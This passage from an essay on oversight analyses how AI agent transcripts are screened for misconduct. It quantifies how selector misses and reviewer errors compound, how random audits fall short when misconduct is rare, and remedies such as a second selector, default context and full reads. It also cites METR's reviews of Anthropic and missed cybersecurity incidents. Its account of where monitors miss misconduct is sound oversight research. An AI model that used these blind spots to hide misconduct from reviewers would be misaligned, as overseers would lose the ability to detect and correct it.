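METR had much more access for its next assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had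 found most informative.

One difference between the public and private reports was a qualifier that the public version left out. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a figure of 1.97. The public sentence was probably true, but it gave readers too much confidence that the speedup was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

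Outside reviewers can catch plain mistakes in how a company summarises evidence, and they depend much less on the company's selection when they can gather evidence themselves. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR wrote that if it had had to rely on the evidence in the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

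### How errors multiply

The system misses a case of misconduct if the selector leaves out the key passage or the reviewer misjudges it. Suppose the selector catches 80% of the passages that reveal misconduct, and the reviewer judges 90% of cases correctly when she sees the passages she needs. Together they catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If a verdict needs two passages, and the selector catches each one independently, they catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%.

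The independence assumption is convenient but unrealistic. If the two passages use similar words, a selector that finds one will usually find the other, and the figure stays close to 72%. But if one passage is a confession and the other an instruction, as in the database case, a program that searches only for confessions will never find both.

The company may not notice any of this, because it usually measures the reviewer's accuracy on the excerpts she saw, and that is still 90%. It may then spend money on improving the reviewer's accuracy when improving the selector would help more. Halving the reviewer's errors would raise the share of single-passage cases caught from 72% to 76%, while halving the selector's misses would raise it to 81%.

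To see what the selector misses, someone has to read transcripts that it didn't flag. The table shows two invented companies, each with 10,000 transcripts. Each company's selector flags 1,000 transcripts and catches 80% of the ones with misconduct. An auditor then reads 300 of the other 9,000 at each company, chosen at random.

| | Misconduct is common | Misconduct is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with misconduct | 1,000 | 10 |
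| Flagged by the selector | 800 | 8 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 720 | about 7 |
| Left among the unflagged transcripts | 200 | 2 |
| Expected number in the auditor's 300 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the auditor finds none | 0.1% | 93% |

The audit works well when misconduct is common. If it found seven cases in 300, the company would estimate about 210 among the 9,000, close to the true number, and would learn that its 90% figure was misleading.

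When misconduct is rare, the auditor will probably find none, and that result is harder to interpret. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained misconduct, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding none therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% of 9,000 is 90 transcripts, and the selector caught only eight, so the audit alone can't rule out that the selector is missing more than nine cases in ten. To show with the same confidence that it had missed no more than two, the auditor would have to read about 5,700 of the 9,000 without finding misconduct.

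The auditor must also recognise misconduct when she reads it, but if she misses 10% of it, the limit rises only from 1% to 1.1%. It matters more that the sample comes from everything the company cares about, not just from what the selector searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company was assembling files to share with METR when it found the transcripts that its July search had missed. A random sample of the transcripts in that search would never have included them.

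Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Recovering known cases is a useful test, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would recover all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, and Anthropic designed the wider search after seeing them.

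A company can also improve its apparent accuracy by setting difficult cases aside. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested eight versions of a system based on GPT-4o, each of which sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. The standard version matched human coders on 69.6% of the questions. It matched them on 79.0% of the questions where all eight versions agreed, although none of its answers had changed. These figures imply that it matched them on only about 40% of the remaining questions.

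If people review only the questions on which the eight versions disagree, they will miss many possible errors. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. These questions account for more than half of the standard version's apparent errors. Some may instead be mistakes by the human coders, which the reviewers would also miss.

### Remedies and what they cost

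Every remedy that gives reviewers more to read takes time they could spend on other cases. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners get less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity. So a company that gives its reviewers longer excerpts but no extra time may get worse reviews.

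Suppose a reviewer works 40 hours a week. She can judge 2,400 excerpts at one minute each, or 480 if added context means each takes five minutes. To send her fewer excerpts, the company makes its selector stricter, and the share of misconduct it catches falls from 80% to 60%. Even if the added context raises the share of that misconduct she recognizes from 90% to 95%, she will catch only 57% of all cases, down from 72%. It would be better to add context only where a verdict is likely to depend on it.

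Excerpting reduces L, but this only delays the point at which a growing load exceeds capacity. By Naito's formula, if capacity stays fixed, a permanent 95% cut in the load delays that point by 11.4 years when the total load grows by 30% a year, and by only 4.3 years when it doubles every year. Naito's analysis is theoretical and concerns institutions such as patent offices, which can't easily control how much people submit. A company reviewing its own agents could also run fewer of them.

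A link from each excerpt to its place in the source is easy to add if the company already stores the source, so the company has little excuse for leaving it out. Evidence that links improve verdicts is more limited. Farzi and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust an AI's summaries more and spend less time editing them, but greater trust is good only if the summaries are accurate. People also often ignore links to outside sources, though most of Warren's participants opened documents that were on the same screen.

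If a review system shows the surrounding lines by default, reviewers see them without having to click anything. Five turns on either side of a flagged one, at 100 words a turn, would take a little over four minutes to read, so the three excerpts in the database case would take about 13 minutes. The whole transcript would take about eight hours. The experiments on film recommendations suggest also showing the user's original request, which is short and often explains what follows. Both additions may still miss the one line that matters, but they are quick enough to read that they could be shown by default with any excerpt that could lead to a serious penalty.

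Stating the selection rule takes only a sentence or two and can, in theory, completely change what the evidence means, as it did for the vendor's three sentences. But Brenner's students leaned towards the side they had read despite being warned, so the system should also report how many transcripts the selector searched, how many passages it considered, and how many of those supported the opposite conclusion. The system should also explain how any score works. In Yorke's experiment, sending every answer that scored below 0.99 to a human would have meant reviewing between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version of the system.

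A company that can't reveal what it removed can still let outsiders say whether the removals mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, begins with a statement that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement takes very little effort and shows readers where they are relying on METR's word.

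A second selector that looks for contrary passages has better experimental support. Judges did better with two advocates than with one in most of the debate experiments, and a single critic was often enough. If the second selector also caught 80% of the key passages, independently of the first, together they would catch 96%, and a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would catch 86% of cases. This requires roughly one more model pass over the transcript, which usually costs far less than a person's time.

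But two models may miss the same things. If Yorke's eight versions had made errors independently, at about 30% each, we would expect all eight to be wrong on fewer than one question. They all gave the same apparently wrong answer on 191. The second selector should therefore have a different model if possible, and certainly a different task. In the database case, a selector told to find every instruction the agent had received would probably have found page 6, while a second search for confessions would not.

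A right of completion, like the one Rule 106 gives the opposing party in a trial, lets someone with a stake in the verdict add what an excerpt left out. The engineer could have sent the three sentences to the database administrator, who would have recognised his own order at once. Consulting someone causes a short delay, and a person who was involved in the misconduct might use the warning to hide it. The agent could also choose a passage in its own defence, and a program could check that the words were genuine and show who had written them. Courts have used this right for centuries, but no experiment covered here has measured how much it improves verdicts. METR's terms in November gave it a weaker version, which let it tell readers that Anthropic had removed something important but not show them what was removed.

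Reading a random sample in full takes more work than any other remedy on the list, but it is the only one designed to measure how much the selector misses. Three hundred transcripts of 400 pages each come to 120,000 pages, which at two minutes a page is 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. A company can read fewer transcripts by sampling more heavily where a miss is more likely or more harmful, for example among transcripts that almost triggered the selector or agents that could delete data, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall rate. Even 30 full reads would be worth doing, because they would almost certainly reveal a selector that was missing misconduct in one transcript in ten, though they would provide little evidence about rarer failures.

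Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to answer "cannot tell", although each use of that answer creates work because someone then has to open the source. The evidence that reviewers will use it is mixed. Only one of the models judging internet standards made much use of a similar option, and Xu's judges often left the "conflicting" label unused. A company can test whether its reviewers use the option by including some excerpts that nobody could judge without the source. A reviewer who gives a firm verdict on all of them is guessing, and is probably guessing on some of the real cases too.
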